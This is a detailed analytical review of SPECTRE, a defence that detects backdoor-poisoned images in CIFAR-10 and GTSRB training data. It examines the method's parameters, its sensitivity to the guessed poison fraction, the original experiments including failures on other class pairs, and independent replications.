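The 2-way attack was the hardest of the three at every α above zero. That may be because the two triggers pull the poisoned images into separate clusters, as Hayase and colleagues saw in a stronger 2-way attack. Even at α = 4, SPECTRE missed 30 of 250 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues' full results list only 13 missed for what looks like the same attack, and they do not explain the difference.

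Hayase and colleagues conclude that the exact value of α does not matter much. The table supports this for values between 2 and 8, though it covers only three attacks, with one trained network for each. They also did not need to tune α to their own attacks, because Dong and colleagues had already recommended α = 4 as a rule of thumb after trying the score on synthetic data, word embeddings and the images with dead pixels. In Dong and colleagues' synthetic data, the best α fell as the outliers spread over more directions, which matches the pattern in the 1-way attack.

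### Choosing how many directions to keep

SPECTRE also needs a value for the effective dimension k, the number of principal directions that it keeps before whitening. The defender cannot simply choose the k that catches the most poison, since nobody has labelled the poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues use the mean QUE score as a stand-in. For each k from 1 up to some maximum, their algorithm does the following:

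1. It runs SPECTRE with that k and sets aside the points that SPECTRE would delete.
2. It computes the covariance of the points that remain.
3. It whitens the whole class with that covariance, suspects included.
4. It computes the QUE scores again and takes their mean.

It then keeps the k with the highest mean.

The mean QUE score of a class equals Σ wⱼλⱼ, the weighted average of its variances after whitening. If the suspects are the poisoned points, the remaining points are clean and give the right covariance for whitening, so the poison produces a variance well above 1 when the suspects are added back. If the suspects are a random selection, removing them barely changes the covariance, and every variance is near 1. If most of the poison stays among the remaining points, whitening cancels out its variance.

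In the two-axis example, k = 1 keeps only axis 1, where poisoned and clean points look the same. SPECTRE sets aside the 188 most extreme points on that axis, which reduces the variance of the rest to about 0.80 and gives the whole class a mean score of 1/0.80 ≈ 1.24. With k = 2, SPECTRE sets aside nearly all the poison and some clean points, and the mean score is about 1.74, so the rule correctly selects k = 2. Adding 98 directions of variance 1 would lower the mean to about 1.27, because those directions share the weight without adding any excess. The rule therefore tends to choose a k that is large enough to include the poison but not much larger.

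The k = 1 result also shows that the mean score is above 1 even when SPECTRE has found nothing. Deleting the most extreme points always leaves the rest less spread out than the whole class, so scores are informative only when compared with each other.

Hayase and colleagues compared the automatic choice with two fixed values, and with the best k that they could find by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned:

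| Choice of k | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k in hindsight | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic choice works almost as well as choosing with hindsight. Its worst case is probably an attack with very few poisoned images, since 87.1% and 90.3% correspond to 27 and 28 images out of 31 (or 54 and 56 out of 62). The worst case for k = 100 must be an attack with more poisoned images, because no whole number of images out of 31 or 62 gives 4.0%.

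It is less clear that every fixed k would fail. Hayase and colleagues support that claim with two attacks that need incompatible values of k. A clean-label attack with 500 images needs k to be at most about 55, and a 2-way pixel attack with 31 images needs at least 85. But the 2-way attack succeeded on only 0.2% of test images even without a defence, so missing it would have done no harm. A fixed k of about 50 might have handled the attacks that worked, but Hayase and colleagues do not report results for one.

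*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, a later paper that shares two authors with the SPECTRE paper, fixes k at 32 throughout and describes the projection as mainly a way to save computation. That is hard to reconcile with the results for k = 20 and k = 100, although the later defence filters participants in a shared training process instead of single images.

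The search over k also takes a lot of computation. If the maximum is 100, as in the plots in the SPECTRE paper, the algorithm as written runs the robust estimator 100 times per class, or 1,000 times for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Implementers can save time by trying fewer values. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, includes an independent implementation whose documentation, *detection_pretrain.spectre*, describes trying several squared values of k and keeping the best.

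### Choosing the class

The defender doesn't know which class the attacker has targeted, so SPECTRE runs the search over k on every class, records each class's highest mean QUE score, and cleans the class where that score is highest.

In the example, the poisoned class scores about 1.74, while a clean class of the same shape would score at most about 1.25, so the rule easily picks out the target. The gap is narrower for smaller attacks. With 31 poisoned points instead of 125, and correspondingly fewer deletions, the poisoned class would score about 1.19 and the clean class about 1.08.

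On CIFAR-10, Hayase and colleagues checked the rule on every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time, and it picked the right class each time. This is strong evidence that the rule works on the attacks in their collection. The cut-off excludes a few weaker attacks that still worked to some extent. One was a 1-way attack that used a faint striped pattern on 31 images and succeeded 32% of the time.

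A high mean score shows only that a class contains a small group of images unlike the rest. If 125 deer photographs taken at night were five standard deviations from the others, the deer class would score 1.74 with no poison in it. The rule works only if the poisoned group is more unusual than any natural group in any other class. If it picks the wrong class, every poisoned image stays in the training set.

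The rule also assumes there is exactly one target class. An all-to-all attack on ten classes has ten, because the trigger makes the model label images from each class as the next class. Each class then holds about a tenth of the poisoned examples, and SPECTRE would clean only one class.

The rule always selects the class with the highest score, however low that score is, so it cannot identify a dataset as clean. If the dataset is clean, a defender who allows for 500 poisoned images would delete 750 genuine ones, which is only 1.5% of CIFAR-10 but 15% of the class they come from.

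A defender can guard against choosing the wrong class by cleaning several, but this deletes more clean data. When Qi and colleagues tested SPECTRE, they deleted suspected examples from the half of the classes with the highest QUE scores. For an attack with 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, this means 225 deletions in each of five classes, or 1,125 in all. Even if these include all the poisoned images, the other 975 are clean. That is 2.0% of the clean data, which matches the false positive rate that Qi and colleagues report for several attacks of this size. Cleaning only the right class would have deleted 75 clean images, or 0.15%. The spectral signatures defence, which they ran on all ten classes, deleted about 4.2%.

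Their version also deleted 7.5% of the images when CIFAR-10 contained no poison, or 750 images from each of five classes. Comparing false positive rates across papers therefore requires knowing how many classes each version of SPECTRE cleaned.

*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses a different rule. For each class, it divides the average QUE score of the suspects by the average score of the rest, and it keeps the top fifth of the classes, rounded up. In the two-axis example, this ratio would be about 21 for the poisoned class and at most about 7 for a clean one, a wider gap than the mean score gives.

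The paper tested this rule on ten classes of handwritten digits, with 30% of the participants malicious, and ran each setting 20 times. When the defender could rule out at least one digit, the rule always kept the true target. When the defender couldn't rule out any, the rule sometimes missed the target, even though it kept two of the ten classes. The participants sent in averages, whereas SPECTRE filters single images, so these results do not show how well the ratio would work for SPECTRE.

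## Does the defender need to know how many examples are poisoned?

Yes, the defender needs at least a rough figure, because SPECTRE takes the poison fraction ε as an input and has no step that estimates it. The method picks the effective dimension and the target class automatically, and its estimator works without knowing which points are poisoned. But the estimator returns only a mean and a covariance, so the defender has to supply the expected level of corruption.

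Hayase and colleagues planted the poison themselves, so they could set the number of deletions from the true count, whereas a real defender would have to guess that count. They allowed the same number of deletions to the two defences they compared with SPECTRE, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

### Where the guess enters

The pseudocode uses ε in four places:

1. The robust estimator uses it to decide when the remaining points look clean enough to stop, and how many extreme values to tolerate before deleting some.
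2. The search for k sets aside 1.5εn suspects at each candidate k.
3. The choice of class compares the scores from that search.
4. The final step deletes the 1.5εn examples with the highest QUE scores.

The estimator is fairly insensitive to errors in ε, the defender's guess at the poisoned fraction. Its covariance filter stops when no quadratic polynomial of the data has a variance above 1 + Cε log²(1/ε), where C is a constant the paper does not specify. For ε = 2.5%, the threshold is 1 + 0.34C. Tripling ε raises it to 1 + 0.50C, and dividing ε by three lowers it to 1 + 0.19C, so a ninefold range of guesses changes the allowed excess over 1 by a factor of less than three. In the two-axis example, the poison raises the variance to about 3.7, so the filter would start deleting points at all three settings unless C is above about 5.

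The pseudocode also passes the original ε to the filter, even though pairing the points roughly doubles the corrupted share. The unspecified constants can absorb this factor of two.

The tuning that Diakonikolas and colleagues used makes the filter more sensitive to a wrong guess about the amount of poison, because it ties the number of deletions to that guess. In the two-axis example, about 123 of the 2,562 pairs contain a poisoned image. At the correct ε of 2.5%, the tuned filter would delete between 32 and 96 pairs. With a guess three times too low, it would delete at most 32, leaving about three quarters of the bad pairs in the estimate.

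### What a wrong guess costs

A wrong guess harms the defence most directly in the final step. The table shows what happens to the deer class with 125 poisoned images when the defender guesses a third of the true number, the correct number, or three times too many.

| Poisoned images expected | ε | Images deleted | Clean images deleted, at least | Poisoned images left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
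| 42 | 0.83% | 63 | 0 | 62 |
| 125 | 2.5% | 188 | 63 | 0 |
| 375 | 7.5% | 563 | 438 | 0 |

With the high guess, SPECTRE removes at least 438 clean deer images, which is 8.8% of the class but only 0.9% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The low guess leaves at least 62 poisoned images in the training set, even if SPECTRE ranks every poisoned image above every clean one.

Whether 62 poisoned images are enough for a backdoor depends on the trigger. When Hayase and colleagues planted 62, the single-pixel attack succeeded 33% of the time, the faint striped pattern 74%, and one of the clean-label attacks 86%. When they divided the 62 images among two or three different trigger pixels, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to what happens after filtering, because the remaining poisoned images would be those with the lowest scores, not a random selection.

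SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times as many images as the defender guesses are poisoned, so a guess that is too low by up to a third still allows enough deletions. If 125 images are poisoned, a guess of 84 allows 126 deletions, but a guess of half the true number allows only about 94 and leaves at least 31 poisoned images. With that many, the pixel attack rarely worked, but the striped pattern still worked about a third of the time. Guessing too high is therefore safer than guessing too low, as long as the defender can spare the clean images that are deleted.

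Confusing the poisoned share of the whole dataset with the poisoned share of the target class can produce a much larger error. Someone who reads that a typical attack poisons 1% of a dataset might enter ε = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a 1% attack puts 500 poisoned images in the target class, but that setting corresponds to only 50, so SPECTRE would delete 75 images. At least 425 poisoned images would remain, which is plenty for a backdoor.

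Unequal class sizes add another complication. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,211 training images in 43 classes, or about 912 per class. Fifty poisoned images would make ε about 5.5% in a class of average size, less in larger classes and more in smaller ones. The pseudocode uses a single ε for all classes, so the number of poisoned images it assumes grows with class size. The version that Qi and colleagues tested starts from a number of images instead of a fraction, and never deletes more than half of a class.

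The two-axis example suggests that SPECTRE can still choose the right k and the right class when the guessed number of poisoned examples is off by a factor of three. For guesses of 42, 125 and 375, the poisoned class has a mean QUE score of about 1.32, 1.74 and 2.42, compared with at most about 1.10, 1.25 and 1.68 for a clean class of the same shape. In all three cases, k = 2 is the better choice for the poisoned class. The example assumes normally distributed data and an accurate estimate of the clean covariance, so it is weak evidence about real networks.

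### The authors' sensitivity test

Hayase and colleagues say that performance is not sensitive to the choice of deleting 1.5εn examples. They tested this on three pixel attacks: one trigger with 500 poisoned images, two triggers with 250, and three triggers with 125. For each attack, they varied the number of deletions from zero to twice the number of poisoned images. The share of the poison removed barely changed once the deletions reached the number of poisoned images.

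This is good evidence that the QUE score ranks the poison well. Nearly all the poisoned images that SPECTRE finds are at the very top of its list, so it matters little whether the defender deletes 1, 1.5 or 2 times the true number. But all three attacks tested were ones that SPECTRE handles well. It removed between 95% and 100% of the poison in the full results for these settings.

The test varied only the number of images deleted at the end, not the ε given to the robust estimator, so it does not show what happens when the defender's guess is wrong throughout. The flat part of the curve also does not help a defender who guesses far too low, since deleting 63 images removes at most 63 poisoned ones.

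The test also measured only the poison removed, not the clean data lost. In the attack with 500 poisoned images, raising the number of deletions from 500 to 1,000 removes almost only clean images, about a tenth of the class.

Testing SPECTRE with a wrong ε throughout would take little compute. It would only require rerunning the filter on existing representations, without training new networks, and all the defence runs in the SPECTRE paper together took about 200 CPU-core hours. SewoongLab, the research group behind the paper, hosts the original code on GitHub, along with a later toolkit for testing backdoor attacks and defences.

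### What SPECTRE costs when there is no poison

If the dataset is clean, the correct ε is zero, and any higher guess makes SPECTRE delete genuine images. Qi and colleagues tested their version of SPECTRE on two unpoisoned datasets. On CIFAR-10, it deleted 7.5% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 92.0%, which raised the error rate by about a third. On GTSRB, it deleted 3.1% of the images, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.9%.

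The number of deletions does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In the same study, STRIP, a defence that checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when an image is blended with others, deleted 10.3% of clean CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. SPECTRE probably does more harm because it deletes the most unusual images of a class, and a network may learn more from those than from typical ones. SPECTRE's deletions also all came from five of the ten classes.

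Cleaning only one class does much less damage. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) deleted images only from the class with the highest QUE score, as the original method does. On clean CIFAR-10, this removed 1.5% of the data and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 91.6%. The two studies used different networks, which is probably why their starting accuracies differ. Both deletion figures are consistent with a defender allowing for 500 poisoned images.

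In both studies, when there was poison, Qi and colleagues set the number of deletions to 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images. This was reasonable because it tests how well SPECTRE ranks images, separately from how well a defender can guess the amount of poison. But these detection rates, like those in the original paper, are for a defender who already knows that amount. Guessing too low will leave more poison in the data, and guessing too high will raise the false positive rate above the reported figures.

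Even when the defender knows the true number of poisoned examples, SPECTRE can delete a lot of clean data and lower accuracy if that number is large. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that slightly warps the images and poisons 5% of the whole dataset. SPECTRE deleted 22.7% of the clean data, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

### Choosing ε without knowing it

The simplest approach is to choose the largest attack worth defending against and use its ε. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 500 poisoned images would cover every attack size in the SPECTRE paper. On clean data, this lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the defender cleaned one class and by 2.1 points when they cleaned five. The approach doesn't help against a larger attack, and the effect of an inflated ε on the estimator remains untested.

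SPECTRE chooses k by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest mean QUE score. The same method would not work for ε, because deleting more images raises the score whether or not they are poisoned. In the two-axis example, the clean class's score rises from at most 1.10 to at most 1.68 as the guess rises from 42 to 375, so this method would usually pick the largest guess.

The defender could instead delete every image whose QUE score is above a fixed value, however many there are. In the two-axis example, a cut-off of 11 would catch about 119 of the 125 poisoned images and delete only about 4 clean ones, and it would delete about as few from a class with no poison. This works so well because the clean points in the example follow a normal distribution, so they very rarely score high. Hayase and colleagues found that real representations can have much heavier tails when too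 many directions are kept. The right cut-off would then depend on the dataset. They did not test a rule of this kind.

According to its documentation, BackdoorBench's implementation takes a percentile instead of a poison fraction and treats examples above that percentile as poisoned. But choosing the percentile still implies a guess about the amount of poison. For example, a 95th-percentile cut-off on a class of 5,125 images would delete about 256 of them, as many as the original rule would delete if the defender expected about 171 poisoned images. The same cut-off would also delete about 5% of a clean class.

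## What did the authors' own experiments show?

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on 84 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. In their main experiments, where the target class was deer, SPECTRE removed at least 90% of the poison from every attack that worked, including many that the two older defences missed. With other pairs of classes, it failed against some attacks that used several triggers. The paper reports these failures only in an appendix, and the claims in its abstract don't account for them.

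### The set-up

Hayase and colleagues trained a ResNet-32, a small, standard image classifier, for 200 passes over the data. They took each image's representation from the second-to-last block of layers, where 64 feature maps of 8 by 8 values give the 4,096 numbers mentioned earlier. They added 15, 31, 62, 125, 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 clean images of the target class, so ε ranged from 0.3% to 10%.

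The authors trained one network on each poisoned dataset. For most attacks, they then ran three defences, each deleting 1.5 times as many images as the authors had planted, and retrained once after each defence. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an attack success rate of 0.1% on trucks means the trigger worked on one truck.

The two older defences were the PCA defence and activation clustering. Activation clustering splits the images into two groups, and Hayase and colleagues used an oracle that always picked the group with the larger share of poison. They then deleted images drawn at random from that group, re-running the clustering before each draw, until they reached the deletion limit.

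The oracle helps clustering, but the limit on deletions hurts it. Suppose one group held all 500 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones. Deleting the whole group would remove all the poison along with the 1,000 clean images, whereas deleting 750 of its images at random would remove only about 250 poisoned ones. The clustering results therefore compare the methods fairly at a fixed number of deletions, but they understate how much poison the original method could remove.

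### Pixels and stripes

Two of the three families of attack, the pixel attack and the stripe attack, used trucks labelled as deer. The stripe attack added faint stripes to the whole image, with a strength of 6 (presumably out of 255 brightness levels) and a period of four pixels. Both attacks also came in *m*-way versions. In the 2-way stripe attack, half of the poisoned images had horizontal stripes and half had vertical ones, and the test images had both.

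When 500 poisoned images were split among three single-pixel triggers, using one trigger at test time fooled the undefended network 74% of the time, and using all three together fooled it 99% of the time.

This table gives the attack success rate before and after each defence for some of these attacks.

| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | PCA defence | Clustering | SPECTRE | Poisoned images SPECTRE removed |
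|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% | 249 |
| 2 pixels | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 495 |
| 3 pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% | 122 |
| 1 stripe pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% | 493 |
| 1 stripe pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% | 0.0% | 123 |
| 1 stripe pattern | 31 | 31.8% | 32.9% | 44.0% | 0.3% | 28 |
| 2 stripe patterns | 125 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 124 |

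The full results cover 30 pixel and stripe attacks, of which 19 succeeded more than 10% of the time on an undefended network. SPECTRE cut the success rate of all 19 to 0.4% or less. The PCA defence brought only one below 10%, the single-pixel attack with 500 images, and clustering brought none below 20%. Clean accuracy never fell below 92.5%, so deleting up to 750 images from one class did no visible harm.

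The PCA defence was much worse at removing striped images than pixel-stamped ones. With 500 poisoned images in each attack, it removed 471 when they were pixel-stamped but only 19 when they were striped. It stopped none of the stripe attacks that worked without a defence.

Some of the mid-range figures are very noisy. Against the 3-pixel attack with 125 images, the PCA defence removed no poison, yet the attack success rate dropped from 61.6% to 34.8%. With the same number of images, the undefended success rate was 62.7% for one pixel, 10.6% for two and 61.6% for three, and nothing in the design of the attacks explains the dip. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, reran their experiments with several random triggers and got similar results whenever the backdoor took hold. Chance could easily produce a 20-point difference between two defences in these tables, but it cannot explain SPECTRE's 19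 results near zero, particularly as the removal counts agree with them.

### Too few poisoned images to find

In tests with 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE found none of them in any family of attack and deleted about 22 clean images instead. The attacks were also ineffective, succeeding at most 1.8% of the time on an undefended network.

With 31 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 30 for one pixel, 25 for two and none for three. It also found none of the 31 in the 2-way stripe attack, which succeeded 5.7% of the time without a defence and 2.1% after SPECTRE. That drop is probably noise, since the success rate also fell, to 1.0%, after the PCA defence, which removed no poison either.

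So SPECTRE stops finding poison at roughly the point where these attacks stop working, which is convenient for the defender. This would make sense if poisoned and clean images separate because the network learns the trigger. But the result is specific to these triggers, and an attack that needed only 15 images would use less poison than the smallest amount SPECTRE detected here.

### Clean-label attacks

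In the third family the labels are correct. The attacker takes real pictures of deer, alters them so that they are harder to recognise, and adds a 3-by-3 patch of black and white pixels in each corner. The network can't easily learn these pictures from the deer alone, so it learns to rely on the patches. Hayase and colleagues tried three ways of making the pictures hard:

- an ℓ2 perturbation, which limits the total size of the change to the image
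- an ℓ∞ perturbation, which limits the change to each individual colour value
- interpolation with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that can blend a deer into something else

These attacks can be strong with very little poison. With 62 images, the ℓ2 version succeeded 85.6% of the time. SPECTRE removed all 62, the PCA defence removed none and clustering removed 5. The results for the other two versions were similar:

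| Attack | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by PCA defence | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ2 | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

SPECTRE removed every poisoned image in all 12 clean-label attacks that used 62 or more. With 31 poisoned images, it removed all of them in the attacks that used either kind of perturbation and none in the attack that used a GAN, but at that number no version of the attack succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

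For this attack, Hayase and colleagues report only how many poisoned images each defence removed. They used the published attack code, which doesn't retrain the network after the removal, and didn't add that step. This hardly matters for SPECTRE, because a network can't learn a trigger that no longer appears in its training data. It matters more for the other two defences. In one ℓ∞ attack, clustering removed 245 of the 250 poisoned images. The 5 it missed would almost certainly have been too few to create a backdoor, so a table of attack success rates would have shown clustering performing as well as SPECTRE.

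The attack designed to fool human inspectors was the easiest for SPECTRE to defend against, probably because its alterations make the pictures unusual in ways that a network detects. A truck with one changed pixel, by comparison, differs from other trucks only in that pixel. The four patches also cover 36 pixels, or about 3.5% of the image.

### What each step contributes

Hayase and colleagues also tested whether SPECTRE needs all its parts by running it with some removed. Their comparisons of α cover the scoring, and those of k cover the choice of dimension. To test the whitening, they compared three versions on 18 attacks: QUE scores on unwhitened data, QUE scores after ordinary whitening with the covariance of all the points, and the full method with the robust estimate.

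| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 3 pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| 2 stripe patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| 2 stripe patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| ℓ2 clean-label | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| GAN clean-label | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |
| All 18 attacks | 5,250 | 2,819 (54%) | 4,070 (78%) | 5,211 (99%) |

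The 2-way stripe attack with 125 poisoned images gives the strongest evidence for the robust estimator. The attack succeeded 88% of the time, and only the full method found any of the poisoned images.

Without whitening, the QUE score removed exactly as many poisoned images as the PCA defence in 13 of the 18 attacks. That would happen if the automatic search had returned k = 1, because the two scores rank the images identically when there is only one direction. So a better score helps little without whitening, at least for most of these attacks.

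Ordinary whitening did better than might be expected, since it leaves no excess variance for the QUE score to weight and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The resulting score is probably close to the distance from the centre, which is enough when the poisoned images are far out in many directions. That seems to be true of the clean-label attacks, where ordinary whitening found nearly all the poison. The robust estimator therefore helped mainly with pixel and stripe triggers, where ordinary whitening missed a third of the poison and the full method missed about 1%.

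### Other pairs of classes

All the results so far have deer as the target class. In an appendix, Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attack on nine more pairs of classes, using one or three pixels and 125 or 500 poisoned images. With truck-to-deer, this makes ten pairs, in which each class is the source once and the target once.

Against a single-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poisoned examples for every pair of classes. The highest remaining attack success rate was 7.5%, for dogs classified as cats. Much of that is probably ordinary error, since unpoisoned networks also confuse cats and dogs.

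The PCA defence was much less consistent. With 500 single-pixel images, it had worked very well on truck-to-deer, but it brought the attack below 5% on only four of the ten pairs. It left between 9 and 305 poisoned images in place, against at most 7 in the 2018 experiments. Tran and colleagues used some triggers shaped like an X or an L, which are larger than one pixel and may be easier to detect. The two implementations may also differ in some important way. Either way, the size of SPECTRE's lead over the PCA defence depends partly on which attacks are tested.

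SPECTRE had trouble with the 3-pixel attack. With 500 images and no defence, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on every pair.

| Source → target | 500 planted: removed by SPECTRE | 500 planted: success after SPECTRE | 125 planted: removed by SPECTRE | 125 planted: success before and after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → truck | 374 | 57.6% | 47 | 86.8%, 2.5% |
| Bird → dog | 375 | 9.9% | 27 | 59.8%, 19.6% |
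| Dog → cat | 400 | 14.6% | 1 | 53.3%, 66.8% |
| Frog → bird | 300 | 4.8% | 0 | 20.8%, 21.1% |
| Deer → automobile | 461 | 0.7% | 0 | 53.6%, 34.6% |
| Ship → frog | 428 | 0.6% | 119 | 91.8%, 0.2% |
| Cat → ship | 482 | 0.4% | 113 | 44.8%, 0.5% |
| Horse → airplane | 489 | 1.8% | 108 | 57.4%, 1.4% |
| Automobile → horse | 498 | 0.0% | 122 | 59.8%, 0.1% |
| Truck → deer | 486 | 0.0% | 122 | 61.6%, 0.0% |

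The worst result with 500 poisoned images was airplane-to-truck, where SPECTRE missed 126 of them and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. With 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed one from the cat class, and the attack succeeded more often afterwards than before. In the deer-to-automobile attack, neither SPECTRE nor the PCA defence removed anything. The success rate was 53.6% before either defence, 34.6% after SPECTRE and 65.7% after PCA, but these differences are just training noise.

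The undefended figures for automobile-to-horse and bird-to-dog are identical to the last digit in all four attacks, which must be a copying error. They probably belong to automobile-to-horse, because they fit badly with the other bird-to-dog results. With one pixel and 125 images, the bird-to-dog attack succeeded 95.6% of the time after clustering had removed 13 poisoned images, but the figure listed for no defence is 75.8%. The removal counts and the success rates after each defence differ between the two pairs, so the error doesn't affect the results for SPECTRE.

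SPECTRE sometimes stopped the attack even when it missed many poisoned images. In frog-to-bird, 200 poisoned images survived the filter, but the attack succeeded only 4.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% when just 125 were planted. In airplane-to-truck, 126 survived, and the attack succeeded less often than the 86.8% achieved by planting 125. The images that SPECTRE misses may be the ones from which the network learned the trigger least well, though two comparisons between single runs can't establish that.

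### Why some pairs are harder

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the difficult cases the network merges the representations of poisoned and clean images at an earlier layer, making them hard to tell apart by the second-to-last block. They leave this to future research. *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the SPECTRE paper as a chapter, describes a more general trade-off in choosing a layer. Late layers mix the directions that mark the poison with those the network uses for natural images, but early layers haven't yet developed the features that reveal the poison.

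If that is right, running SPECTRE on a different layer might prevent some of the failures. The choice of layer comes from Tran and colleagues, who picked the second-to-last block because their own method removed the most poison there on average. That layer may not be the best one for SPECTRE, or for every pair of classes.

A pattern in the table fits this explanation, though Hayase and colleagues don't discuss it. The first four pairs each join two animals or two vehicles, and from these SPECTRE removed only 60% to 80% of the poison when there were 500 poisoned images and at most 38% when there were 125. The other six pairs join an animal and a vehicle, and SPECTRE removed at least 86% of the poison from those, apart from deer-to-automobile with 125 images. A network's representations of dogs and cats tend to stay close together until late in the process, so a poisoned dog probably looks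 more like a clean cat than a poisoned truck looks like a clean deer. The table covers only ten pairs with one run each, but it suggests that truck-to-deer, the pair used for all the main pixel and stripe results, was a favourable choice for SPECTRE.

A second possible cause of the rows with zero removals is that SPECTRE cleaned the wrong class. The check of the class rule used a 33% cut-off for the success of one trigger on its own. In the deer-to-automobile and frog-to-bird attacks with 125 images, one pixel succeeded only 15.9% and 6.6% of the time, so the check didn't cover them. Hayase and colleagues don't say whether the zeros come from the ranking or from the choice of class.

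### The claim in the abstract

According to the abstract, SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful". The results support this for pixels and stripes on trucks labelled as deer, and for clean-label attacks on deer, if "completely" means that the backdoor stops working. SPECTRE usually left a few poisoned pixel and stripe images behind.

The claim is false for the other pairs. SPECTRE reduced one attack's success rate only from 99.5% to 57.6%, and the appendix includes cases in which none of the three defences works well. It would be more accurate to say that SPECTRE stopped every single-trigger attack in the paper that worked without a defence, and most of the multi-trigger ones. That would still be a large improvement on the two older methods. In the 3-pixel attacks with 500 images, SPECTRE removed more poison than either of them on every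 pair.

Hayase still makes the stronger claim in the dissertation, writing that the defence neutralised all attacks known when it was proposed. The reprinted chapter leaves out the experiments on other pairs, which are evidence against that claim.

### A later test on other networks

The dissertation also contains a newer test of SPECTRE on ordinary stripe attacks like those in the 2021 paper. Hayase trained a larger network, a WideResNet-34-5, on only the truck and deer classes of CIFAR-10, and planted 300 striped images. The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time. SPECTRE, which could delete 450 images, missed about 105 of the striped ones (35%). In 2021, with the same two classes, it had missed one of 250.

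Hayase doesn't explain the difference. The network was bigger, had only two classes, and lacked batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations during training. Any of these could change how the poisoned images are distributed among the clean ones. The test ended with a count of the images removed, so the success rate after retraining is unknown. But in the same setting, 100 newly planted striped images gave a success rate of 79.1%.

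The result was the opposite on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Hayase further trained a ConvNeXt, a more modern image network that had already been trained, on two classes that included 100 striped images. The attack succeeded every time, and SPECTRE removed all 100 striped images.

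## Have independent tests confirmed the results?

Independent tests have largely confirmed SPECTRE's results on CIFAR-10, where it removed nearly all the poisoned examples in a range of attacks that Hayase and colleagues did not try. Its results on other datasets are mixed, and on a traffic-sign dataset it removed none of the poisoned examples in several attacks.

The most thorough tests come from a group led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton University, who had no part in developing SPECTRE. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* tests a new kind of attack against strong defences, including SPECTRE. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* compares SPECTRE with the group's own defence. This report calls them the ResNet-20 study and the ResNet-18 study, after the networks they used, which have 270,000 and 11.2 million parameters respectively.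 Both studies give averages over three runs, whereas Hayase and colleagues trained one network per setting.

### Nine attacks on CIFAR-10

Leaving aside the attacks that Qi and colleagues built to evade this type of defence, the two studies cover nine attacks:

- BadNet and Trojan stamp a patch on the image.
- Blend mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image.
- Dynamic and ISSBA give every image its own trigger.
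- WaNet warps the image slightly.
- TaCT's trigger works only on images from one source class. To teach the network this, the attacker also stamps the trigger on images from other classes and leaves their labels correct.
- CL and SIG are clean-label attacks. CL is the kind that Hayase and colleagues tested, and SIG overlays a wave pattern.

The table shows how much poison SPECTRE removed, and how often the attack succeeded before and after.

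| Attack | ResNet-20: poison removed | ResNet-20: attack success | ResNet-18: poison removed | ResNet-18: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100% | 99.9% → 0.8% | 100% | 100% → 0.8% |
| Blend | 96.4% | 89.0% → 5.7% | 100% | 93.5% → 2.4% |
| Dynamic | 99.8% | 97.5% → 7.7% | 100% | 99.3% → 4.8% |
| ISSBA | 100% | 95.3% → 1.0% | 92.8% | 100% → 1.5% |
| TaCT | 100% | 96.5% → 1.7% | 100% | 99.6% → 1.0% |
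| CL | 100% | 93.6% → 1.6% | 100% | 99.8% → 1.6% |
| Trojan | not tested | not tested | 100% | 99.9% → 1.7% |
| SIG | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 80.2% → 0.8% |
| WaNet | not tested | not tested | 88.7% | 93.9% → 2.7% |

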